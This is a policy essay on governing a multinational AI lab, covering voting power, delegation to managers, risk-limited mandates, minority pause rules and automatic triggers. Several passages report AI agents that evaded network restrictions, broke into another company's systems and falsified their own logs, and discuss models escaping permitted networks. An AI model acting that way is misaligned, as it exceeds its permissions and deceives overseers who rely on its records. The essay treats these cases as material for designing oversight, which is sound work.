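The United States can veto IMF amendments and quota changes because they require 85% of the votes and it holds 16.49%, which leaves the other members with only 83.51%. A country with 14.9% would pay the IMF almost as much but have no veto.

The American veto covers only decisions with that threshold. Investment decisions need 70% of the votes, according to Forethought, so to block one the United States must find allies with more than 13.5% of the votes. It also cannot pass anything alone. An amendment it favours still needs the support of members with another 68.5% of the votes.

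A difference of four percentage points can determine whether a group of members can block a decision. Under Intelsat's interim rules, some important decisions, including those on the budget, contracts and launches, needed 12.5% of the votes on top of the American share. After 60 days, this requirement fell to 8.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5% between them, so the Europeans could no longer block those decisions if the three sided with the United States.

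### Who controls Intelsat for AGI?

In MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", the United States holds 52% of the equity, so it can decide every ordinary question alone. Every other member is a dummy on these questions, as Luxembourg was, and the United States scores 100% on both indices.

It can also block any major decision, because major decisions need two thirds of the votes. Whether it can pass one alone depends on how much of the other equity carries votes: the 15% that the eight other founders share, the 10% for countries in good standing and the 23% for sale. Companies' shares carry no votes, so each share a company buys raises the American proportion of the votes.

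| Whose equity carries votes | Equity that votes | US share of the votes | Can the US reach two thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 67% | 77.6% | Yes |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 77% | 67.5% | Yes |
| Founders and other countries that buy all 23% | 90% | 57.8% | No |
| All of these | 100% | 52% | No |

The United States falls below two thirds of the votes only if more than 78% of the equity carries votes. At the start, when only the founders vote, it would be well above that threshold. If companies bought the whole 23%, it would stay above it indefinitely. The plan's list of major decisions does not include the timing of share sales, so the United States could probably also decide when other countries may buy shares.

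It is unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes. Forethought's draft treaty sets votes in proportion to equity, which would seem to include these countries. However, it lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members but not for non-members, and a board seat requires more than 1% of the investment. The simplest reading is that these countries receive income but no votes.

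The real check on the United States is therefore the separate consent of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. Forethought's summary of the plan requires this consent for major decisions, but the draft treaty requires only two thirds of the votes. This may be an oversight, since the plan otherwise treats limits on American power as essential. But governments would sign the treaty, not the summary, and under the treaty the United States could at first release model weights or keep China out by itself. It could also amend the treaty alone, including the voting rules.

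If the treaty did include the founders' consent, and only founders voted, a major decision would need the United States and any five of the other eight. The American Banzhaf index would fall from 100% to 25%, and each of the others would have about 9%. New Zealand would have the same voting power as Germany, whatever each had invested.

Later investors would gain much less from their votes. Suppose China bought all 23%, the eight smaller founders split their 15% equally, and countries in good standing had no votes. China would have about a quarter of the votes, but the United States and any five other founders would already have more than two thirds, and nothing could pass without them. China's vote could therefore never change the result of a major or ordinary decision. A government would be unlikely to buy the second-largest stake on those terms, so the founders would have to choose between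 selling shares to other states and keeping the vetoes for themselves.

### Penrose's square-root rule

Penrose also asked how a council could give every citizen of its member states the same influence. Votes in proportion to population give too much influence to people in large countries.

Citizens influence the council indirectly, by helping to decide how their country votes. If everyone votes by tossing a coin, one citizen decides a national vote among N people only when the rest split evenly. For large N, the probability of that is roughly √(2/(πN)), which is inversely proportional to the square root of the population. The United States has about 65 times as many people as New Zealand, so a New Zealander is about eight times as likely as an American to decide the national vote. To give the two citizens equal influence, the United States needs about eight times New Zealand's influence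 in the council. Penrose's rule therefore makes a country's voting power proportional to the square root of its population.

Among the nine founders in MacAskill's plan, the square-root rule would cut the American share of the votes from about 45%, if votes were proportional to population, to about 25%. It would raise New Zealand's share from 0.7% to 3%. If India joined as a tenth member, it would have about a third of the votes instead of two thirds. Poland proposed a square-root rule for the Council of the EU in 2007, but the other governments did not accept it.

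The square-root rule equalises influence only if voting power closely follows the number of votes, and whether it does depends on the threshold. The rule also assumes that citizens form their opinions independently. Real voters follow parties and watch the same news, so most national votes are not close, and the chance of an even split depends more on a country's politics than on its size. The argument also hardly applies to a government that does not depend on elections. Still, the rule is a compromise between equal votes and votes by population, and negotiators can calculate each member's votes from census figures without arguing over anyone's contribution.

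### Alliances and preferences

The most serious criticism of power indices is that governments do not vote at random. The political scientists Garrett and Tsebelis made this case in *An institutional critique of intergovernmentalism* (1996), when many scholars were using indices to study the EU. They imagine a council of seven members with one vote each, in which five must agree, and number the members from 1 to 7 by how much European integration each wants. A power index counts 21 possible groups of five and gives every member a seventh of the power.

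Garrett and Tsebelis point out that most of these groups could never form. For example, members 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 cannot form a majority without member 5, because any change that suits both 4 and 6 also suits 5. The only groups of five neighbours are 1 to 5, 2 to 6 and 3 to 7. The three central members belong to all of these groups, while members 1 and 7 belong to one each, so the central members have three times as much influence as members 1 and 7. Garrett and Tsebelis conclude that indices overrate governments with extreme views, especially large ones such as Britain at the time, and underrate moderate ones such as the Benelux countries.

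They also argue that power indices leave out the power to make proposals that others find hard to amend, which they consider at least as important as a veto. *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?* (1999) says that no refinement of the indices can fix this. This omission matters a lot for a joint lab, where the director or a contractor would write most of the proposals, and a council that can only accept or reject a training plan has less control than its votes suggest.

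Felsenthal and Machover (2000) reply in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power* that the distribution of power within one council is worth knowing even when other bodies share the decision. They add that voting power indices can model rules that combine several bodies. Such models can account for vetoes held by other bodies, but they don't show who chooses what goes to a vote.

Their answer on preferences is stronger. Felsenthal and Machover accept in their 2003 paper that an index does not describe how much power a government has on a known issue today. It is mainly useful for designing the rules, when the founders should set aside current friendships, which the charter will probably outlast. Nobody can predict the issues or alliances over a long period, so treating all combinations of votes as equally likely is the best available estimate.

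In their 1999 reply to other defenders of the indices, *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, Garrett and Tsebelis had already objected to this way of treating uncertainty. They argued that results based on equally likely outcomes depend on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. Felsenthal and Machover later answered a similar criticism by noting that a council offers a natural division, because n members can vote yes or no in exactly 2ⁿ ways.

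Ignoring today's alliances is harder to justify for a joint AI lab than for the EU, because MacAskill's treaty is an interim arrangement that might last only a few years, and the founders can already guess some of the disputes, such as how fast to train. But some results do not depend on the coin-toss assumption. Luxembourg's vote could not have changed any outcome, however the other members voted, and the United States would have a veto at the IMF and in Intelsat for AGI under any pattern of alliances. Founders can rely on these findings and treat the percentages as rough guides.

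They can also repeat the calculation to account for likely alliances. In the council where one member has five votes, six members have one each and the threshold is six, the small members have almost no influence separately. If they agree to always vote together, they have six votes and the large member becomes the dummy.

The founders of Intelsat for AGI fall into two groups, the Five Eyes and the four countries that matter most to the chip industry. Suppose the founders' consent applies and only founders vote. If all nine vote independently, each chip country is decisive on about 14% of major decisions. If the Five Eyes always vote together, they need only one more founder, and that figure drops to about 6%. If the chip countries also vote together, they can block every major decision, because six consents are required and only five other founders remain.

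## Which decisions should states keep, and which should managers take?

A member's voting power matters only for questions that reach the council. Governments leave the rest to managers because managers know the work and can decide faster than delegates, who have to wait for a meeting and often for instructions from home.

The manager's knowledge also makes delegation risky. Principal–agent theory studies what happens when one party acts for another but knows things the other cannot easily see and may want something different. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of these relationships in AI, in which the public relies on governments, governments on labs, and boards on executives. A joint lab's manager would also answer to several governments. It could pursue its own aims, such as a bigger budget or a faster release, or quietly favour one government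 over the others. Intelsat's members faced both problems.

### Comsat's overlapping roles

The 1964 *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) made Comsat the manager of Intelsat's satellites, under policies that a committee of members set. Comsat was an American company with private shareholders, and the US president appointed three of its 15 directors. As manager, it drafted the budget, recommended the type of satellite and judged the bids. It was also the American member of Intelsat, with 61% of the votes in the treaty's list (Forethought's figure of 60.1% seems to be a slip). One of its vice presidents, John Johnson, chaired the committee (Pelton, *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry*, 2025).

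The other members kept some control through spending limits. Comsat could sign small contracts alone, but for equipment worth more than $500,000 it had to consult the committee before inviting bids and get the committee's approval before signing. Such approvals were among the 14 matters that needed votes beyond Comsat's own. Comsat also had to give any representative the information they needed to do their job, and members could nominate technicians to help assess designs, although Comsat could refuse a particular person. A joint AI lab should copy the right to information, since a delegate who sees only the manager's summary has little basis for deciding how to vote.

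Comsat ordered the first satellite, Early Bird, before the treaty existed, and the treaty obliged members to honour Comsat's earlier contracts. Similarly, an AI contractor would probably bring an already trained model, and the founders would inherit the choices its engineers had made.

A dispute in the mid-1960s shows how the overlapping roles worked. NASA needed satellite links for the ships supporting its crewed flights and offered to pay for an improved Early Bird. Reinhold Steiner, the Swiss representative, objected that this would delay a much larger satellite that could connect many European countries at once. The committee built NASA's satellite first. Comsat could not have imposed this decision, because choosing a satellite also required votes from other members. But Johnson presented the proposal, argued for it and chaired the debate. Pelton, who worked for Johnson, credits him with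 persuading the committee.

Comsat did not always agree with Washington. Declassified papers in the US National Archives show that Johnson wanted instructions to vote for a European proposal on regional satellites, while an official named Miller was inclined to refuse. Another memo there recommends instructing Comsat to vote for limiting participation in Intelsat's assembly to members. Other governments could not easily tell whether Comsat's position reflected its advice as manager, its interests as a company or American policy.

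### How Intelsat replaced its manager

By 1969 Intelsat had about 69 members, and many wanted an international organisation instead. In Seavey's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985), Washburn, who later led the American negotiators, called the existing arrangement "very much a creature of the United States". The American position paper *INTELSAT Conference Issues* proposed keeping Comsat as manager "at least for the present". The talks took 27 months and ended in a gradual handover.

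The permanent agreement took effect in February 1973. Comsat kept the technical work under a contract that ran until 11 February 1979 and paid Comsat its costs plus an annual fee, COMSAT (1974) reported. An international Secretary General took over the accounts, budgets and records. The Secretary General could observe Comsat's major contract negotiations but not join them, and had no power to supervise Comsat, according to the treaty text on the website of Malta's foreign ministry. A Director General with the power to supervise Comsat had to take office by the end of 1976, so the Director General's management and Comsat's overlapped for about two years.

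In the meantime, the board had to study permanent arrangements, using reports from at least three management consultants from different parts of the world. The treaty also required the Director General to contract out technical work as far as practicable. Washburn said this requirement was hard to negotiate and would give Comsat a role for a long time.

Comsat managed Intelsat for more than 14 years, which was workable because each generation of satellites lasted for years. Forethought's draft treaty for "Intelsat for AGI" is also an interim arrangement, so the contractor would make many of the most important choices under temporary rules. The draft gives the project ownership of the models and other intellectual property, which would make it easier to change contractors. The charter should also require the contractor to hand over training code and records and help its successor for a fixed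 period.

### ESA's mandatory and optional programmes

The European Space Agency (ESA) lets governments choose which decisions they take part in. Under its 1975 convention, every member pays for the mandatory activities, mainly the science programme and basic running costs, in proportion to national income. A majority of members can approve the science programme, but members must agree unanimously on its budget for each five-year period. One government can therefore hold the total down, and the science budget lost purchasing power for years after 1995.

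Most of the European Space Agency's work on rockets, human spaceflight and Earth observation is optional for its member states. The council first accepts a programme by a majority of all members, who then have three months to opt out. The rest pay for the programme, have one vote each on it, and can leave if its costs overrun by more than 20%. France paid over 60% of the cost of developing the first Ariane rocket, while Britain stayed out of human spaceflight for decades.

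An AI lab could use the same order of votes. The whole council, including members that did not plan to take part, would decide whether to allow a programme and set its safety and security limits. The participants would then run the programme and could tighten those limits but not loosen them.

Safety testing and security would be mandatory. ESA's experience suggests that the lab should not fund them by unanimous vote, or it could end up with well-funded models and an underfunded testing team. The charter could instead set the testing budget at a fixed percentage of training spending.

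### The major decisions in Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's draft treaty lists nine major decisions that need two-thirds of the votes. The table covers whether a council could judge each one in time.

| Major decision | Could a council judge it in time? |
|---|---|
| Which company builds the models | Yes. Choosing among bids can take months |
| Limits on the model's constitution, the text that describes how it should behave | Yes, if the council sets them before training |
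| When to deploy a model | Seldom, if every version needs a vote |
| Whether to pass intellectual property to companies | Yes. Waiting mostly costs income |
| When to release weights | Yes. The weights stay secure while members argue |
| Whether to exclude a willing applicant | Yes |
| Whether an outside country is in good standing | Only partly. A cyberattack may need an answer within days |
| Amendments to the treaty | Yes |
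| Enforcing the project's agreements | Only partly. Cutting off access may take minutes, while a penalty can wait |

A council is best suited to irreversible decisions that can wait, such as whether to release a model's weights. Managers are better placed to take urgent decisions that the council can undo later, such as blocking a customer's account. When a decision is both urgent and irreversible, the council has to set the rule beforehand.

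Delegates also need to understand what they are voting on. The draft's example of a limit on the constitution is that the AI should not be loyal to any single country or person. A diplomat can judge that limit as well as an engineer can, but testers should determine whether training has produced a model that meets it.

The list does not include starting, continuing or pausing a training run, so these would presumably be ordinary decisions, which the United States could take alone. The draft does require a responsible scaling policy, approved by two thirds of the votes, that sets stronger safeguards for more capable models. That policy could cover training, but the draft does not specify who would apply it.

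The draft also does not specify who decides whether a question is major. Under INTELSAT's permanent agreement, the board's chair decided whether a question was substantive or procedural, and two thirds of the governors present, each with one vote, could overrule the chair. Without a similar rule, a member with 52% of the votes might classify the deployment of a much stronger model as a routine update.

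### Models that arrive between meetings

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. Intelsat's permanent agreement required its board to meet at least four times a year and its assembly, by default, every two years. In practice the board met more often. According to COMSAT's magazine, it held its 43rd meeting in September 1980, which works out to about one every nine weeks. Washburn put the interval at six weeks by 1985. A board meeting every six weeks would have met only once or twice while Google released its four models.

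The Centre for Future Generations advised the planned European Frontier AI Initiative to move away from consensus on its board and in lower committees, and to mix technical and political members. It cited earlier European ventures as warnings. Its earlier blueprint, "Building CERN for AI", drew a similar lesson from EuroHPC's unclear division of duties. Majority voting would help when one member is holding out, but not much between meetings, because delegates would still need to read papers and get instructions from home. To move fast, a lab therefore has to delegate decisions to managers as well as drop consensus.

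Experts can be slow too. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of another company's systems. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. That delay of about two months is similar to the gap between Intelsat's board meetings.

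Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that labs publish how long each generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Labs would also state in advance which checks must finish before the next step. These times cannot prove that a model is safe, since a long review can still be poor. But a council could use them to decide how much to delegate. If checking takes longer with each generation while building gets faster, the council should give managers less freedom.

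### A mandate with limits

One workable design is for the council to approve a class of models and a risk limit in advance. Managers can then act freely within both, and anything outside them must go back to the council for a decision. Intelsat's $500,000 threshold did something similar for contracts.

Suppose the council issues a six-month mandate for models that are trained with up to 10²⁷ operations and stay on the lab's own machines. The risk limit has two tests. Beginners using the model may score at most five percentage points higher on a set of dangerous biology tasks than beginners using only the internet. In 1,000 trial tasks, the model must also never leave the network it has permission to use.

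The director can deploy a model that was trained with 8 × 10²⁶ operations and passes both tests, then report it at the next meeting. If a model of the same size raises the beginners' score by nine points, it stays switched off until the council has voted. A request to train a model with 2 × 10²⁷ operations goes to the council before training starts.

The mandate would save the council a lot of time. Google's pace in autumn 2026 amounts to about 30 models a year. Discussing each for half a day would take 15 days, but a council that met six times a year for two days would have only 12. If one model in ten fell outside the mandate and the council discussed only those, it would need a day and a half.

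The risk limit needs careful wording, however. A model that passes all 1,000 network trials could still break out in up to about 0.3% of tasks, at 95% confidence. If the lab ran a million tasks a day, that could mean 3,000 breaches. This estimate also holds only if the model behaves the same way in use as in trials. The council should therefore also limit the number of tasks, or require monitoring that would catch a breach.

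A manager could also get around the limits, for example by dividing one large training run into several smaller ones. Even without such evasion, better algorithms would make a model trained with 10²⁷ operations more capable every year. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that such rules "do not eliminate discretion; they relocate it", in this case to whoever designs and runs the tests. That should not be the director, so the job would suit a safety authority independent of management. Because the limits would expire, the council would have to reconsider them regularly.

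The charter should also protect managers from interference. INTELSAT's permanent agreement barred each of its bodies from delaying or interfering with another body's use of its treaty powers. Without such a clause, a government that lost the vote on the lab's mandate could challenge every model released under that mandate.

### Public decision registers

Members also need to see how managers use their freedom. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI labs record each consequential decision before acting on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or reverse the decision. The lab would add the outcome later. One named senior person would own each decision, so that responsibility would not be lost among the members of a committee.

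An independent supervisor would read the full record. The public would see a summary with the owner's name, whether anyone had objected, and what happened. Objectors' names would stay private so that junior staff could speak up safely. A lab could keep details secret for a stated reason and period, but it could not hide that the record exists, even for military work. The register would also cover earlier decisions that shape a release, such as which incidents the lab had classed as minor.

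In a joint lab, the full record should go to the member governments too. For each model released under the mandate, it would list the test results showing that the model was within the limits, and the council could audit a sample. The public version might need a short delay, because rivals could otherwise use it to follow the lab's progress.

The evidence for registers is indirect. Rosenbacke and colleagues compared fifty older mechanisms and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. This supports starting small but does not show that registers prevent accidents, and the researchers accept that the theories they draw on do not show this either. They also warn that a record achieves little unless a bad decision can lead to a correction or penalty. Named managers might become too cautious, so reviewers would judge whether a decision was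 reasonable given what the manager knew, rather than how it turned out.

### Decisions by AI systems

The lab's managers will also delegate, increasingly to AI agents that keep acting on an instruction long after someone gave it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving every agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, an expiry date and only the permissions it needs. A separate system would log each agent's actions, because agents in the OpenAI incident falsified their own logs.

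In November 2026, AI leaders publicly disagreed about how much AI systems should decide. Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI argued for keeping humans in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car.

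The lab's charter could let AI systems advise on reserved decisions but require people to make them. A tired delegate could satisfy that rule by approving an AI's recommendation in seconds, so the charter could also require delegates to write their own reasons for major decisions. The register could record how often they departed from the AI's advice. Some tasks, such as cutting off a user in the middle of an attack, need to happen faster than people can act. In such cases, the charter could let AI systems restrict what the lab does but require a person to decide whether to lift the restriction.

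## Should stopping need fewer votes than going ahead?

A charter could apply the same principle to the council's own votes by letting a minority of members pause the lab but requiring a supermajority to train, deploy or resume. In a council of nine, for instance, three votes might be enough to pause, while the other decisions would need seven.

If a step needs seven votes out of nine, any three members can already block it by refusing. A separate pause vote matters once the council has approved a step, because a training run then continues by default. A delegate who doesn't vote because instructions from home haven't arrived in time in effect counts against a proposal to go ahead, but in favour of carrying on when others call for a pause.

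In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) applies the idea to a US government project with no foreign members. A board of technical experts would need a supermajority to approve a model at each of several checkpoints, including before the main training run, before internal use and before the model gets access to new systems. Resuming after a pause might also require a supermajority, but any member of the technical staff could stop a run.

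Forethought's draft treaty for "Intelsat for AGI" requires two thirds of the votes to deploy a model but seems to leave decisions about pausing training to the United States. MacAskill writes that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be "hugely valuable", but the smaller members could not call a pause themselves.

### Two kinds of error

One argument for requiring fewer votes to stop than to go ahead is that a wrong decision to go ahead may be impossible to reverse, whereas a needless pause wastes time and money while chips sit idle and staff wait.

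Let r be the chance that a proposed step is dangerous. Let F be the chance that the council pauses a safe step, and M the chance that it fails to pause a dangerous one. If a needless pause does harm A and a missed danger does harm B, then

Expected loss = (1 − r) × F × A + r × M × B

Requiring fewer votes for a pause makes the lab more likely to stop safe work and less likely to let dangerous work continue. The best threshold therefore depends on how much more harm a missed danger does than a needless pause, and on how common dangerous steps are.

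Suppose nine members judge each step independently. Each votes to pause 10% of safe steps and 70% of dangerous ones. If one vote is enough, a safe step goes ahead only when all nine stay quiet, which has a probability of 0.9⁹, or 39%. The other 61% of the time, the council pauses for nothing. It misses a danger only if all nine miss it, and 0.3⁹ is about one in 50,000. For higher thresholds, the chance that exactly j members vote to pause is

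P(j) = [9! / (j! × (9 − j)!)] × pʲ × (1 − p)⁹⁻ʲ

where p is 0.1 for a safe step and 0.7 for a dangerous one. The council pauses whenever j reaches the threshold. The last two columns of the table assume that the lab proposes 20 steps a year and that one of them is dangerous.

| Votes needed to pause | Safe steps paused | Dangerous steps paused | Needless pauses a year | Average years between missed dangers |
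|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 99.998% | 11.6 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 23% | 99.96% | 4.3 | 2,300 |
| 3 | 5.3% | 99.6% | 1.0 | 230 |
| 4 | 0.8% | 97.5% | 0.2 | 40 |
| 5 | 0.09% | 90% | 0.02 | 10 |
| 6 | 0.006% | 73% | 0.001 | 4 |

Three votes is a good compromise on these numbers. If each pause lasted a month, a one-vote rule would keep the lab idle for nearly the whole year, while a three-vote rule would keep it idle for about a month. If pausing required six votes, the council would almost never pause needlessly, but it would miss more than a quarter of real dangers.

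Under the formula, the best number of votes to require for a pause depends on how harmful a missed danger is compared with a needless pause. If one step in 20 is dangerous and the two errors do equal harm, five votes, an ordinary majority, minimise the expected loss. Three votes become best once a missed danger is about 40 times as harmful, and two once it is about 850 times as harmful. A government that thinks a released model could help start a pandemic will put the ratio far above 850, while one that mainly fears losing a race might put it below 40. Even if three votes were required for a pause, about half of the council's pauses would be needless, because safe steps are so much more common than dangerous ones. Members should not treat each false alarm as a failure.

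### When members read the same reports

Real members don't judge independently. They read the same test results, often from the lab's own staff, and they talk to each other. Suppose every member follows a shared report on half of all steps and judges independently on the other half, and that the report is as reliable as one member's judgement. A three-vote rule then catches 85% of dangers instead of 99.6%, so missed dangers become about 35 times as common. It also pauses 7.6% of safe steps instead of 5.3%.

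Lowering the threshold to one vote barely helps. The council still catches only 85% of dangers, and it now pauses 36% of safe steps. Nine members who always follow the report do no better than one under any voting rule.

A low threshold therefore helps mainly when members know different things. The lab would probably gain more from letting two or three governments run their own tests on each model than from cutting the threshold from three votes to two. Even with separate tests, all nine members will miss an ability that nobody has a test for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty to halt AI development, argues against putting off a pause, because the field cannot reliably predict when a model will become dangerous.

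### Challenge inspections

AI law offers little guidance on votes of this kind. *The Law of Stop* (2026) compares the provisions for halting AI in forty laws and other instruments. Under a Californian law, for instance, a company must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has changed the system so that it no longer labels its output as AI-made. China's generative AI rules include a duty to stop producing illegal content. These duties apply in particular cases and involve no vote among states, so arms control offers closer models.

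The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member state demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state. The inspection is the precaution, and the rule makes it easy to start and hard to cancel. Under Article IX, the requesting state sends its request to the Executive Council and the director-general at the same time. Once the director-general confirms that the request is complete, preparations begin, and the inspected state may get only 12 hours' notice before the team arrives.

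The Council can cancel the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request, but only if three quarters of all its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Neither of the two states involved can vote. The Council has 41 members, so cancelling takes 31 votes. If both states sit on the Council, only 39 members can vote, and nine of them can block a cancellation by not voting. After the inspection, the Council reviews whether the requesting state abused its right and, if so, whether it should bear some of the cost.

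Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, an inspection would need 30 votes in favour out of 51, so 22 members could block one. A request would also have to rest on data from the treaty's monitoring stations, a member's own technical surveillance, or both, according to *Article IV*, an analysis on the Federation of American Scientists' website. Once under way, an inspection would continue unless a majority of all the members voted to end it.

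No state has tested the three-quarters rule. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the chemical weapons treaty. Its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that no member had requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. Members have instead asked for specially arranged missions in places such as Syria, Ukraine and Britain. OPCW staff cannot start an investigation themselves (OPCW, 2025).

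Sudan is a current example. The United States accuses its army of using chemical weapons in 2024, and Human Rights Watch (2025) urged members to support an investigation, including by challenge inspection. Members have instead used a milder procedure in the same article, a request for clarification, which the other state must answer within ten days. France and other members sent Sudan such a request in March 2026, according to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026), and The National (2026) reported that the process was still going on in September.

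At the Council's July session, Sudan said its own committee had found no evidence, and the United States demanded full access for the OPCW (Flatoff, 2026, *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*). The Council was still examining the allegations in late November (Matiashe, 2026, *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons*). Throughout this time, any member could have demanded an inspection, and Sudan would have had no right simply to refuse it.

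No state has used the right, so the safeguards against abuse remain untested. The low threshold has not been enough to get states to act. A state that requests an inspection openly accuses another government, may have to reveal intelligence, and looks foolish if the team finds nothing. A member that called a pause on a lab its allies had paid for would face similar pressure. In the nine-member example, if that pressure halved each member's chance of voting to pause a dangerous step, from 70% to 35%, the three-vote rule would catch only 66% of dangerous steps. Members might vote to pause more readily if the council's chair collected the votes privately and announced only that three had come in.

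Governments have used one rule of this type, in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The rule let a participant bring back UN sanctions by complaining to the Security Council. The sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China disputed that the move was legal. The three governments may have acted partly because their right to complain was due to expire within weeks.

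### Objections to a minority pause

A pause at one lab does not stop its competitors. A joint lab with a six-month lead could absorb one needless month-long pause a year, but under the one-vote rule it would lose its lead in about half a year. Rivals can also agree to pause together. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a plan under which the United States and China would freeze frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Compute would keep growing during the freeze, so a country that secretly broke the agreement could pass the frozen frontier more quickly each year. If its compute doubled annually, a secret run that took twelve months at the start would take about eleven days by the end. Cheaper monitoring and faster responses would help the agreement last. A joint lab that cannot watch its rivals closely should keep its pauses short.

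Members may also use pauses to bargain. Three governments that wanted a data centre could halt a training run in its tenth week until they got one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which concerns AI chips that enforce agreed rules, describes a similar danger. A group of states with enough votes could write rules that slow down the chips or models one country relies on, perhaps to make it share its technology. Major states would therefore probably each insist on enough votes to block new rules alone.

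The largest funder of a joint lab would probably want the power to end a pause alone, which would let it override the other members' votes. One compromise would be to decide short pauses by the number of members in favor, and longer ones by both that number and the members' share of funding. Even a pause that took only three votes would be harder to misuse than the shut-down switches in MacAskill's plan, which every founding government could access.

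A short pause may also never end, because the three members who called it could refuse to restart.

### Expiry dates and repeat calls

Putting an expiry date on pauses would solve much of this problem. Three votes could start a 14-day pause, after which work would resume unless five members voted to extend the pause. Resuming work would need seven votes only if the pause had been extended. A minority could then pause work for a review, but a longer pause would need a majority.

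Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a faster version of the same idea. An employee who halts a run might have to justify it within an hour, and the board would hear of it within several more hours. Requiring senior approval for halts longer than an hour would also limit sabotage by insiders. Similarly, any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord that stops production while colleagues deal with the problem.

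Letting pauses expire could allow some dangerous steps to go ahead. In the nine-member example, about 9% of dangerous steps would get three or four votes to stop but not a fifth, so the pause would lapse unless someone changed their mind. The lab should therefore have to spend the two weeks running the tests requested by the members who called the pause.

A majority that extends a pause should also state what would end it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses "relaxation conditions" that, once met, raise a treaty's cap on training compute. A joint lab's council could similarly name a test for the model. Once the model passed, five votes could be enough to resume, so three members could no longer block resumption indefinitely.

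Without a limit on repeat pauses, the same three members could start a new one every fortnight. If each member could join only two pauses a year, nine members could call at most six, totalling 84 days. A pause that the council later extended should not count towards the limit, so that members who are usually right don't run out. Members could also have to present new evidence before calling a second pause on the same grounds.

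The charter might borrow the Chemical Weapons Convention's power to cancel abusive requests, but it would have to change the voting threshold. If the three members who called a pause could not vote, only six votes would remain. Three quarters of all nine members is seven, so the members could never cancel a pause. Requiring three quarters of the remaining members, or five of the six, would make cancellation possible.

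### What counts as going ahead

A director who wants to avoid a seven-vote decision can describe a risky step as a continuation of something the council has already approved. Extending a training run by two months or connecting a tested model to the internet could be described this way. A limit on compute would catch only some of these steps, so the charter needs to define which steps require a new vote. The table gives one possible definition.

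| Going ahead: needs the larger majority | Continuing: needs no new vote |
|---|---|
| Starting a run, or exceeding its approved compute | Finishing an approved run within its limits |
| Training a saved copy further to give it new abilities | Testing a saved copy on isolated machines |
| Giving a model new tools, data or network access | Using it with the access it already has |
| Opening a model to outsiders, or releasing its weights | Serving existing users on the approved terms |

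Steps within a mandate the council has already approved would also count as continuing. Some cases will be unclear, such as a safety fix that also makes a model better at planning. Three votes should be enough to put an unclear step in the left-hand column, so that a dominant member cannot classify it alone.

Stopping can be dangerous too. If hospitals use one of the lab's models to detect attacks on their networks, switching it off would leave them exposed. A pause order should name the activities that must stop, such as further training and adding new users, and let protective uses continue unless they are the source of the danger.

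## Should some pauses happen automatically?

A member that votes to pause the lab is telling its partners that their project is dangerous, which governments are reluctant to do. The charter can spare them from making this accusation by including a trigger, a measurable condition that stops the lab without a vote.

The founders choose the condition for an automatic pause before anyone knows which model it will stop. A vote takes place under more pressure, because by then the lab has spent the money, a rival may be close behind, and the engineers who know the model best probably want to finish it. Delegates can easily find respectable reasons to go on. But the founders have to define danger before they have seen it, so an automatic trigger can stop a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. Delegates can at least examine the model they are voting on.

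### Anthropic's withdrawn commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, paired levels of AI capability with safeguards. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level and the safeguards weren't ready. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes this as a binary trigger. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that omitted the commitment.

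Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, so it often could not tell whether a model had passed one. Governments had moved slowly. One company might be unable to build some of the safeguards for the higher levels, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". It also argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead.

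In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders saw the new policy as a broken promise, and some concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, for the research institute GovAI, at first worried that the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became less worried after a closer look. A footnote in the old policy had already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones, and they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

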